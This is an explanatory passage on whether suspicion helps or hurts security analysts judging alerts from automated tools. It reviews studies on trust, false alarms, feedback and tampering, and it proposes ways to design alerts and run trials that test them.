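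A lapse of attention is shorter than fatigue and can happen at any time. The table shows the expected differences between suspicion, fatigue and a lapse.

| Sign | Suspicion | Fatigue | Lapse of attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When it appears | After an odd cue | After long periods of work | On isolated alerts |
| Number of checks | Usually higher | Usually lower | Unusually low for one alert |
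| Perceived malintent | High | Low | Low |
| Effect of a short break | Doubt remains | Performance improves | Little lasting effect |

No single sign is enough to tell suspicion from fatigue. A tired analyst may reread the same alert several times, and one who starts a shift suspicious may finish it exhausted.

In the experiment with 50% and 86% false alarms, participants made faster decisions as the session went on. The researchers suggest that people had learned the task or become tired. The researchers also included two alarms that told participants which answer to choose, to detect lapses in attention. A team running an exercise could do the same, since an analyst who reads such an alert should answer it correctly.

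### The case that suspicion helps

In theory, suspicion helps in security work because the odd cues an attack produces make people suspicious, and suspicious people look for information that helps them recognise the attack. Researchers have measured parts of this chain, but there is little direct evidence that suspicion helps people tell attacks from harmless events.

Hirshfield, Bobko and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Human Operators' Suspicion in the Detection of Cyber Attacks*, first published in 2015, concentrate on the earlier steps. They see suspicion as what moves users from normal work to detecting and reacting to an attack, for example by calling IT or running antivirus software. They used data to identify an underlying structure in different types of cyber attack, then related that structure to users' levels of suspicion, and suspicion to users' thoughts and emotions.

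The researchers write in the abstract that they "demonstrate" the role of suspicion in detecting attacks, but the abstract includes no sample size, detection rate or number of false reports. The results it lists are about what arouses suspicion and how suspicious people think and feel, so they don't establish that suspicious users detect more attacks.

In the unmanned ground vehicle experiment by Gay and colleagues, officers searched for more information during attacks that the aid had missed, which supports another part of the chain. Analysts would ideally do the same when a detection tool fails. It is less clear whether the extra information helped, because the officers' decisions in these scenarios varied widely.

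*Inside the Fence* (Biros, George and Zmud, 2008) reports a field experiment that tested ways of making professionals more alert to the possibility that someone had altered the data they used. Traditional classroom training had no effect. Warnings about possible poor data quality led people to detect more of the altered data. Combining warnings with training just before the task also improved detection, but increased false alarms. Even the best detectors found only 25% of the altered data.

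The increase in mistaken reports suggests that at least part of the improvement came from response bias. Suppose a person goes from finding 10% of altered records and wrongly flagging 2% of sound ones to finding 25% and wrongly flagging 7%. Their sensitivity is about 0.8 in both cases, so they have not become better at recognising manipulation. The change may still be worthwhile, since altered data can do a lot of damage and a mistaken report may take up only a few minutes.

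Biros and colleagues varied warnings and training, which may have worked by making people suspicious or simply by telling them to check the data. An experiment would need to measure suspicion as well as detection to distinguish these explanations.

People who recognise attacks also tend to report less trust at that moment. Pyke, Rovira and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Individual Differences to Cyber Attacks*, gave 142 American students imaginary scenarios involving phishing, ransomware and other malicious software. Those who correctly identified all the attacks reported less trust in the situation than less knowledgeable students. Recognising an attack is a good reason to lose trust, so detection probably lowered trust, rather than low trust improving detection. The more knowledgeable students were also generally more inclined to trust technology, which counts against the idea that people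 who distrust computers in general are best at detecting attacks.

The US Air Force has considered selecting people partly for their tendency to be suspicious. According to Strang, the developers of an entrance exam for cyber careers saw suspicion as a possible sign of a competent operator. Strang found higher suspicion propensity scores among cyber personnel, but this does not show that the highest scorers do the job best. Calhoun and colleagues describe a planned experiment to test whether these scores predict how well people detect phishing, comparing two levels of training and four types of attack. The researchers postponed it because the Air Force Academy had other priorities.

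### The case that suspicion harms

Suspicion can waste time, lead people to investigate harmless events or make them reject genuine alerts. Gay and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of harm, finding that higher suspicion among their 32 officers went with worse combined performance by the officer and the automated aid. They measured performance by how desirable the officers' decisions were and how quickly the officers responded.

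The way performance was measured may partly explain this relationship. An officer who made several useful checks before reaching the right decision would score lower for responding slowly. Giving speed that much weight may well be right for an attack on a moving vehicle, but in a security operations centre, a two-minute delay may do little harm compared with disconnecting the wrong server.

The difficulty of the scenarios could also explain the poor performance. When the aid gave an alert but there was no attack, 95.3% of responses were highly desirable. When there was an attack but no alert, officers took longer, and 17.2% of responses were less desirable while another 21.9% showed over-reliance on the aid. An attack that the aid misses is harder to handle than a false alert and also arouses more suspicion, so suspicion and poor performance could occur together even if suspicion did no harm.

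Suspicion may even have helped within the hardest scenarios. The officers who relied too much on the aid may have been the least suspicious of those facing an attack it had missed. If so, more suspicion would have improved their decisions, although suspicion and performance would still be negatively related across all eight scenarios. To test this, researchers would have to compare more and less suspicious officers facing the same attack.

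The results on response time also appear to conflict. In a 2017 thesis on the same kind of vehicle and aid, Gay reports a negative correlation between suspicion and response time. Taken literally, this means that more suspicious operators responded faster, whereas in the 2019 article they responded more slowly. Gay may have given faster responses higher scores, which would remove the conflict, but the abstract doesn't describe the scoring.

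There is less evidence that suspicion makes security analysts reject true alerts. The cry wolf effect does not show this, because it can arise from distrust or a sensible judgement that most alarms are false, without any thought of an intruder. Experiments in which people judge whether others are lying have had mixed results. In some, suspicion made people better at recognising lies but worse at recognising true statements, with little change in overall accuracy. If analysts behave the same way, suspicion would help them catch forged alerts but also make them reject more genuine ones. The net effect would depend on how common forged alerts are.

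Forged alerts are probably rare in most security operations centres. Suppose ten of every 1,000 alerts that recommend disconnecting a server are forgeries, and 200 are genuine. If suspicion helps analysts recognise three more of the forgeries but makes them reject ten more of the genuine alerts, it helps overall only if following a forged alert does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a genuine one. That could easily be true of a log server but not of an ordinary office computer.

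### Testing the missing link

A team could test the effect of suspicion by having two randomly chosen groups of analysts judge the same mixture of true, false and forged alerts. One group would first receive a believable report that someone may have tampered with the alerting tool. The report should contain no clue about which alerts are forged, since a clue could improve detection without making anyone suspicious. The team would tell everyone afterwards that the report was part of the exercise.

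Each analyst would answer the suspicion questions after one randomly chosen alert. If the report did not raise perceived malintent, uncertainty and cognitive activity, any difference in performance would not be good evidence about suspicion. The team should also shuffle the alerts separately for each analyst to separate the effect of the report from fatigue.

The exercise needs many more true alerts than the seven in the false alarm experiment. If an analyst normally catches 80% of threats, an estimate of that rate from seven true alerts is typically off by about 15 percentage points. With 40 true alerts the error is about six points, and averaging across analysts reduces it further. The exercise also needs many forged alerts, which the team should score separately from ordinary false alarms.

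If the analysts who received the report reject more forged alerts than the other group and the same number of genuine ones, suspicion has probably improved their sensitivity. If they reject more of both, they may only have become more reluctant to act, and the team would have to weigh the forgeries they caught against the threats they missed. If they make the same decisions but take twice as long, the report has slowed them down without improving detection.

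## Changing alerts and procedures so that doubt follows the evidence

If analysts reject too many genuine alerts or follow forged ones, changing the alerts, or what analysts can check, is more useful than telling everyone to trust the tool more or be more careful. Such instructions would probably change how analysts treat good and bad alerts alike. The aim is for analysts to doubt the tool more when it is wrong or someone has altered it, and less when it is right.

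### The alert threshold

When analysts ignore alerts because few are true, the team can raise the score an event needs to trigger one. For example, if a higher threshold cut the company's daily alerts from about 1,090 to 380, and the true ones from 90 to 80, alert precision would rise from 8% to 21%.

A team with time to check every alert would lose money by this change. It would save 710 checks at $15 each, or about $10,700 a day, but miss ten more threats at $5,000 each. A team that can check only 400 alerts a day would find about 33 threats by picking at random from the old queue, but 80 by checking the whole new queue. Sorting the old queue by score and working from the top would do about as well, and would keep the low-scoring alerts available if an investigator needed them later.

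More accurate warnings seem to improve people's responses. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a 2021 experiment on phishing warnings based on other users' reports. The warnings' accuracy rate mattered more than the number of reports or who had sent them. Higher accuracy helped people detect more phishing with fewer false positives and made them less anxious.

Raising the alert threshold reduces false alarms but causes more missed attacks, because it doesn't make the detector better at telling attacks from harmless events. The threshold is too high if the detection rate in regular tests with known attacks falls more than planned, or if investigators keep finding intrusions that scored just below it.

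### Telling analysts about the tool's errors

Analysts who know how a tool tends to fail may be able to compensate for its errors. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested this with 70 people who searched sonar images for naval mines. Half the images contained a mine. In some blocks of images, an automated aid drew a rectangle around each suspected mine. The aid was correct on about 83% of the images throughout, but the researchers varied the balance between missed mines and false alarms.

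| Result per 100 images | Fewer false alarms | More false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms (50 images without a mine) | 6 | 12 |
| Missed mines (50 images with a mine) | 11 | 5 |
| Alert precision | 87% | 79% |

All participants worked with both settings, but only half were told which one was in use and what errors to expect. Those participants trusted the aid more. Their response bias also stayed steadier, at 1.12 with fewer false alarms and 1.09 with more. Among the others it fell from 1.12 to 1.01, which means they reported mines more readily when the aid did. The steadier response seems more sensible, since the share of images with mines had not changed.

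Telling people about the aid's errors increased their trust in it but did not improve their sensitivity in detecting mines. Participants were right about 81% of the images with the aid at one setting and 82% at the other, compared with 84% in their second block without it. Practice may have helped in that block, but there is little sign that the aid was useful.

The instructions also show that an error rate can mislead. Participants heard that the aid would give a false alarm on 12% or 24% of the trials, but these were percentages of the images without mines. The false alarm rates across all images were 6% and 12%. A security team could avoid this confusion by giving counts, such as "16 of this rule's last 200 alerts were real, and it missed two of our 20 test attacks".

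Such figures are easy to provide, but they go out of date, and they give false reassurance after an intruder has altered the tool. The team should put a date on them and check whether they change what analysts do. The figures are not helping if analysts say they trust the tool more but follow its wrong recommendations as often as before, or if analysts start closing 92% of alerts because 92% are false.

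### Feedback on past alerts

People can also learn how reliable a tool is from experience, if someone tells them when it was right. *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust* (Chen, Mishler and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments on phishing emails that compared this kind of feedback with a description of the system's reliability. Feedback brought participants' trust closer to the system's actual reliability, both in their ratings and on an objective measure. The description raised only the trust they reported.

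Chiantera, Arciulo and Di Nocera (2026), in *Cybersecurity Warnings as Safety-Relevant Learning Mechanisms*, come to a similar view, but they cite the 2018 experiments and a 2021 follow-up rather than present new data. They reviewed 17 studies of security warnings and found no clear evidence that any of the studies told participants whether they had responded correctly. Their selection probably exaggerates this gap, because it leaves out the experiments by Chen and colleagues, which did give feedback and which the review cites elsewhere.

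Research on AI advice has a similar gap. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey in which only 6 of 124 studies gave participants feedback on outcomes. The paper's own analysis suggests that explanations improve the combined performance of people and AI mainly when people can learn whether the AI was right. Some experiments may therefore have found disappointing results for explanations because participants couldn't learn which ones to believe.

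At work, feedback takes effort because someone has to establish whether each alert was a real threat. Alerts that analysts close unread would otherwise never be checked, so a senior colleague could thoroughly investigate a random 20 of them each week. If 2% of these alerts were real threats, one week's sample would have about a one-in-three chance of including any, but eight weeks' samples would have a 96% chance. The colleague should use records from outside the alerting tool, because an intruder who controls the tool could otherwise control the feedback too.

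Analysts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. After one embarrassing miss, they may escalate every alert from the same rule for a month. Or they may improve on alerts they have had feedback about but not on unfamiliar ones, which suggests that they have memorised answers.

### Supporting evidence

An analyst who has the relevant facts to hand has less need to rely on a general opinion of the tool. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) studied this at a commercial security operations centre in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert*. Five interns thought aloud while investigating 200 alerts, with two interns investigating each alert. The alerts included 22 from attacks that the researchers had replayed on the network sensors.

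The interns nearly always looked at how the affected machine had behaved. But in about half of the 400 investigations, they did not consider the detection rule's purpose or look at related alerts. Kersten and colleagues then built a tool with a tab for each type of information. It filled in some details automatically and offered ready-made searches for others, including how often an alert had appeared before.

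About a year later, four other interns used the tool on 18 of the same alerts, for a total of 36 investigations. The table shows how often analysts gathered each type of information in the two studies.

| Information | Attacks: no tool | Attacks: tool | Other alerts: no tool | Other alerts: tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose and relevance of the rule | 80% | 100% | 49% | 100% |
| Related or earlier alerts | 50% | 100% | 48% | 75% |
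| Behaviour of the affected machine | 98% | 95% | 97% | 94% |
| Evidence about the attack or attacker | 89% | 100% | 54% | 69% |

The median number of actions per investigation fell from 8 to 5.5 for attacks but stayed at 4 for other alerts. Kersten and colleagues warn that the simplest of these other alerts may take longer with the tool. One intern found that an attacker had never managed to connect, which was enough to dismiss the alert, but went on investigating the attacker's address.

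These results are promising, but the researchers did not measure suspicion, and they compared how the analysts worked, not whether they were right. They counted actions from what the interns said aloud, and some of the saving may come from searches that the tool ran for them. In an earlier experiment by Kersten and others, following the same sequence of steps raised the odds of a correct decision by 167%, enough to take someone from 60% correct to 80%.

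Showing people less information about an alert can help them judge it correctly. ContextBuddy, the assistant built by Singh and colleagues, selects the facts that seem most relevant to an alert. Each of the 13 participants judged four alerts with all the information, four with only the assistant's selection and four with the option to switch between the two. They were right 65% of the time with all the information, 87% with the selection and 65% when they could switch.

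Most of that improvement came from harmless events that the AI tended to mistake for attacks. With the selection, participants gave 11 more correct answers out of 52, and seven of these were about such events. Nobody judged those events correctly with all the information, or with the option to switch. The option to switch always came last, so tiredness may have contributed to the errors there. Only one participant had ever used an intrusion detection system, and experienced analysts might make better use of the full information.

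Selecting evidence for analysts can also hide what they need. ContextBuddy learns from past investigations, so it might leave out a field that has never mattered before but would now reveal tampering. The evidence it shows can be wrong, too. In *Judging Phishing under Uncertainty*, an online survey of 489 people, advice about the particular email worked better than generic advice, but mistakes in the email-specific advice could make people less accurate. A team should therefore look separately at alerts where the supporting evidence was misleading. If analysts do worse on those alerts than they did before the new display, the display has made the tool more persuasive without making it easier to check.

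### Wording and frequency of high-confidence alerts

An alert can describe the same event assertively ("attack in progress") or with a hedge ("possible attack"). In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras observed people sorting alerts with an AI tool in a simulated security operations centre. Participants accepted assertive recommendations more readily than hedged ones, including some who had been sceptical before. Long runs of high-confidence alerts made people quicker to accept nearly everything, while more varied confidence levels slowed this down.

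Participants who saw misleading recommendations early on kept checking and overriding the tool even when its later recommendations were correct. If this also happens in practice, analysts who are given a tool before it works properly may keep doubting it long after its faults are fixed. A team could first run the tool in the background and show analysts its alerts only once its error rate is acceptable.

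The evidence for all this is weak. Malamas and Koutras report neither the number of participants nor any statistical tests. They write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, which makes it unclear how they compared people who had met an early error with people who had not. The most sceptical participants may have been sceptical from the start. The results also concern reliance on the tool, not suspicion.

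A cautious team could still match its wording to each rule's record, for example by reserving "very likely an attack" for rules whose alerts are true at least 90% of the time. However, analysts may dismiss genuine alerts that have weaker wording. In the simulation, participants who already resisted the tool took cautious phrasing as confirmation of their doubts. The team can test the wording's influence by showing different analysts the same practice alerts with randomly chosen wording. If acceptance depends more on the phrase than on the evidence, the wording needs to change.

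A security team should correct an overconfident tool's confidence scores rather than count on analysts to learn to discount them. *Learning to Trust* (2026) examines whether people can correct for misleading scores. In its task, people judge whether an AI is right and immediately learn the answer, but analysts rarely get answers that quickly.

How often people see a format also affects whether they heed it. Chiantera and colleagues describe research by Vance and others in which people were more likely to ignore security warnings that resembled ordinary notifications. Requiring a distinctive action, such as moving a slider, reduced the problem. A team could require such an action for its few most serious alerts, but if every alert required it, analysts would soon do it without thinking.

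### An independent check for tampering

An intruder who controls the alerting tool can forge everything it shows, so analysts who suspect tampering need a record that the tool cannot alter. For example, a separate sensor could copy network traffic to a store with its own administrator accounts. The analyst with the log-server alert could then see whether the server had sent data to the unfamiliar address.

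The team can also test the tool by generating ten harmless events a day that should always set off an alert. If an intruder suppressed a random 20% of alerts, at least one test would fail on 89% of days. But every test would pass if the intruder hid only their own activity, so the team still needs the separate record.

A second system costs money, takes time to use and needs protection of its own. At ten minutes each, independent checks of all 1,090 daily alerts would take about 180 hours. It makes more sense to require a check only before actions that would help an intruder, such as disconnecting a log server or switching off monitoring. Five such checks a day would take less than an hour.

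Checking alerts against a separate record can fail without anyone noticing. Analysts may stop checking because the record always matches the alerting tool, or the two may share a data source and so contain the same false information. The team can test for shared data by altering the tool's data in an exercise and seeing whether the record stays accurate. It should also see whether analysts look at the record without a reminder.

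### A trial of a new alert

Suppose a team has redesigned its alerts to show related alerts and each rule's track record. It recruits 80 analysts, from several companies if necessary, to judge 60 past cases whose causes it already knows. It randomly assigns half of the analysts to the old design and half to the new one. In each case, an automated aid recommends escalating or closing the alert. It is right in 40 cases and wrong in 20, and both groups of cases include real threats and harmless events.

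Half the analysts in each group, again chosen at random, work with a tampered aid. For them, the team reverses ten of the 40 correct recommendations in ways that would help an intruder, such as advising them to close a genuine alert about data theft. The other 50 cases are the same for everyone. The team can then see whether analysts notice the tampering, and whether those who do also start to reject good advice.

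Each analyst sees the cases in a different random order. Everyone agrees beforehand to take part in an exercise that may include misleading information, so any suspicion this causes should be similar in all the groups. Analysts answer the suspicion questions once, straight after the last case and before they learn the correct answers to the cases. Because this gives only one score per person, the intact and tampered aids must be tested on separate groups.

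The trial can detect only fairly large effects. If the share of wrong advice that people follow has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, comparing two groups of 40 analysts gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 13 points. Comparisons within the tampered condition involve only 20 analysts per design, so the difference must be about 18 points to have the same chance of being detected.

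### Scoring correct and incorrect advice separately

The team should record how often analysts follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice. The invented figures below show why. They cover the old alert and two possible new ones, all with an intact aid.

| Invented result | Old alert | New alert A | New alert B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average trust (1–7) | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Followed advice overall (60 cases) | 70% | 70% | 70% |
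| Followed correct advice (40 cases) | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| Followed wrong advice (20 cases) | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Correct decisions | 70% | 83% | 57% |

Trust and overall agreement are the same for all three designs. But with alert A, analysts are much better at telling good advice from bad, and with alert B they can't tell the difference at all.

Trust also did not track accuracy in the ContextBuddy study. Average trust was 4.95 when participants saw only the assistant's selection and 4.94 when they could switch, but their accuracy was 87% and 65% respectively. Trust was highest, at 5.23, when participants had all the information, although their accuracy was again only 65%.

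Scoring responses to correct and wrong suggestions separately can also show that a group is more discerning, not just more stubborn. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined cases where an AI disagreed with a person's first answer. People with experience of AI switched to a wrong suggestion 32% of the time, compared with 40% for people without it, and to a correct suggestion 47% of the time, compared with 51%. They switched less often in both cases, but the difference between their two rates was slightly larger, at 15 percentage points compared with 11.

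The team should compare suspicion scores in the same way. In another invented example, perceived malintent with the old alert averages 2.6 out of 5 when the aid is intact and 2.8 when it has been tampered with. With the new alert, the averages are 2.1 and 3.3. Both designs average 2.7 overall, but only the new one makes analysts clearly more suspicious when someone has altered the aid. The team should also check that uncertainty and cognitive activity rise with perceived malintent, and that analysts follow fewer of the ten reversed recommendations.

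Before adopting alert A, the team has to consider how often its aid is wrong in real work. In the trial the aid was right in two-thirds of cases, so analysts who accepted all its advice would have scored 67%, compared with 83% for alert A. If the real aid is right 95% of the time, the same analysts would make about 89% of decisions correctly with alert A, but 95% if they accepted everything. At these rates, accepting everything produces fewer errors whenever the aid is right more than 87.5% of the time. Alert A could still be the better choice if accepting wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice.

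An improvement in the trial may also fade with time. None of the 17 studies in the review by Chiantera and colleagues tested whether the effect of a warning persisted or carried over to new situations. The team could repeat the trial with fresh cases after three months, when analysts will be used to the new design.
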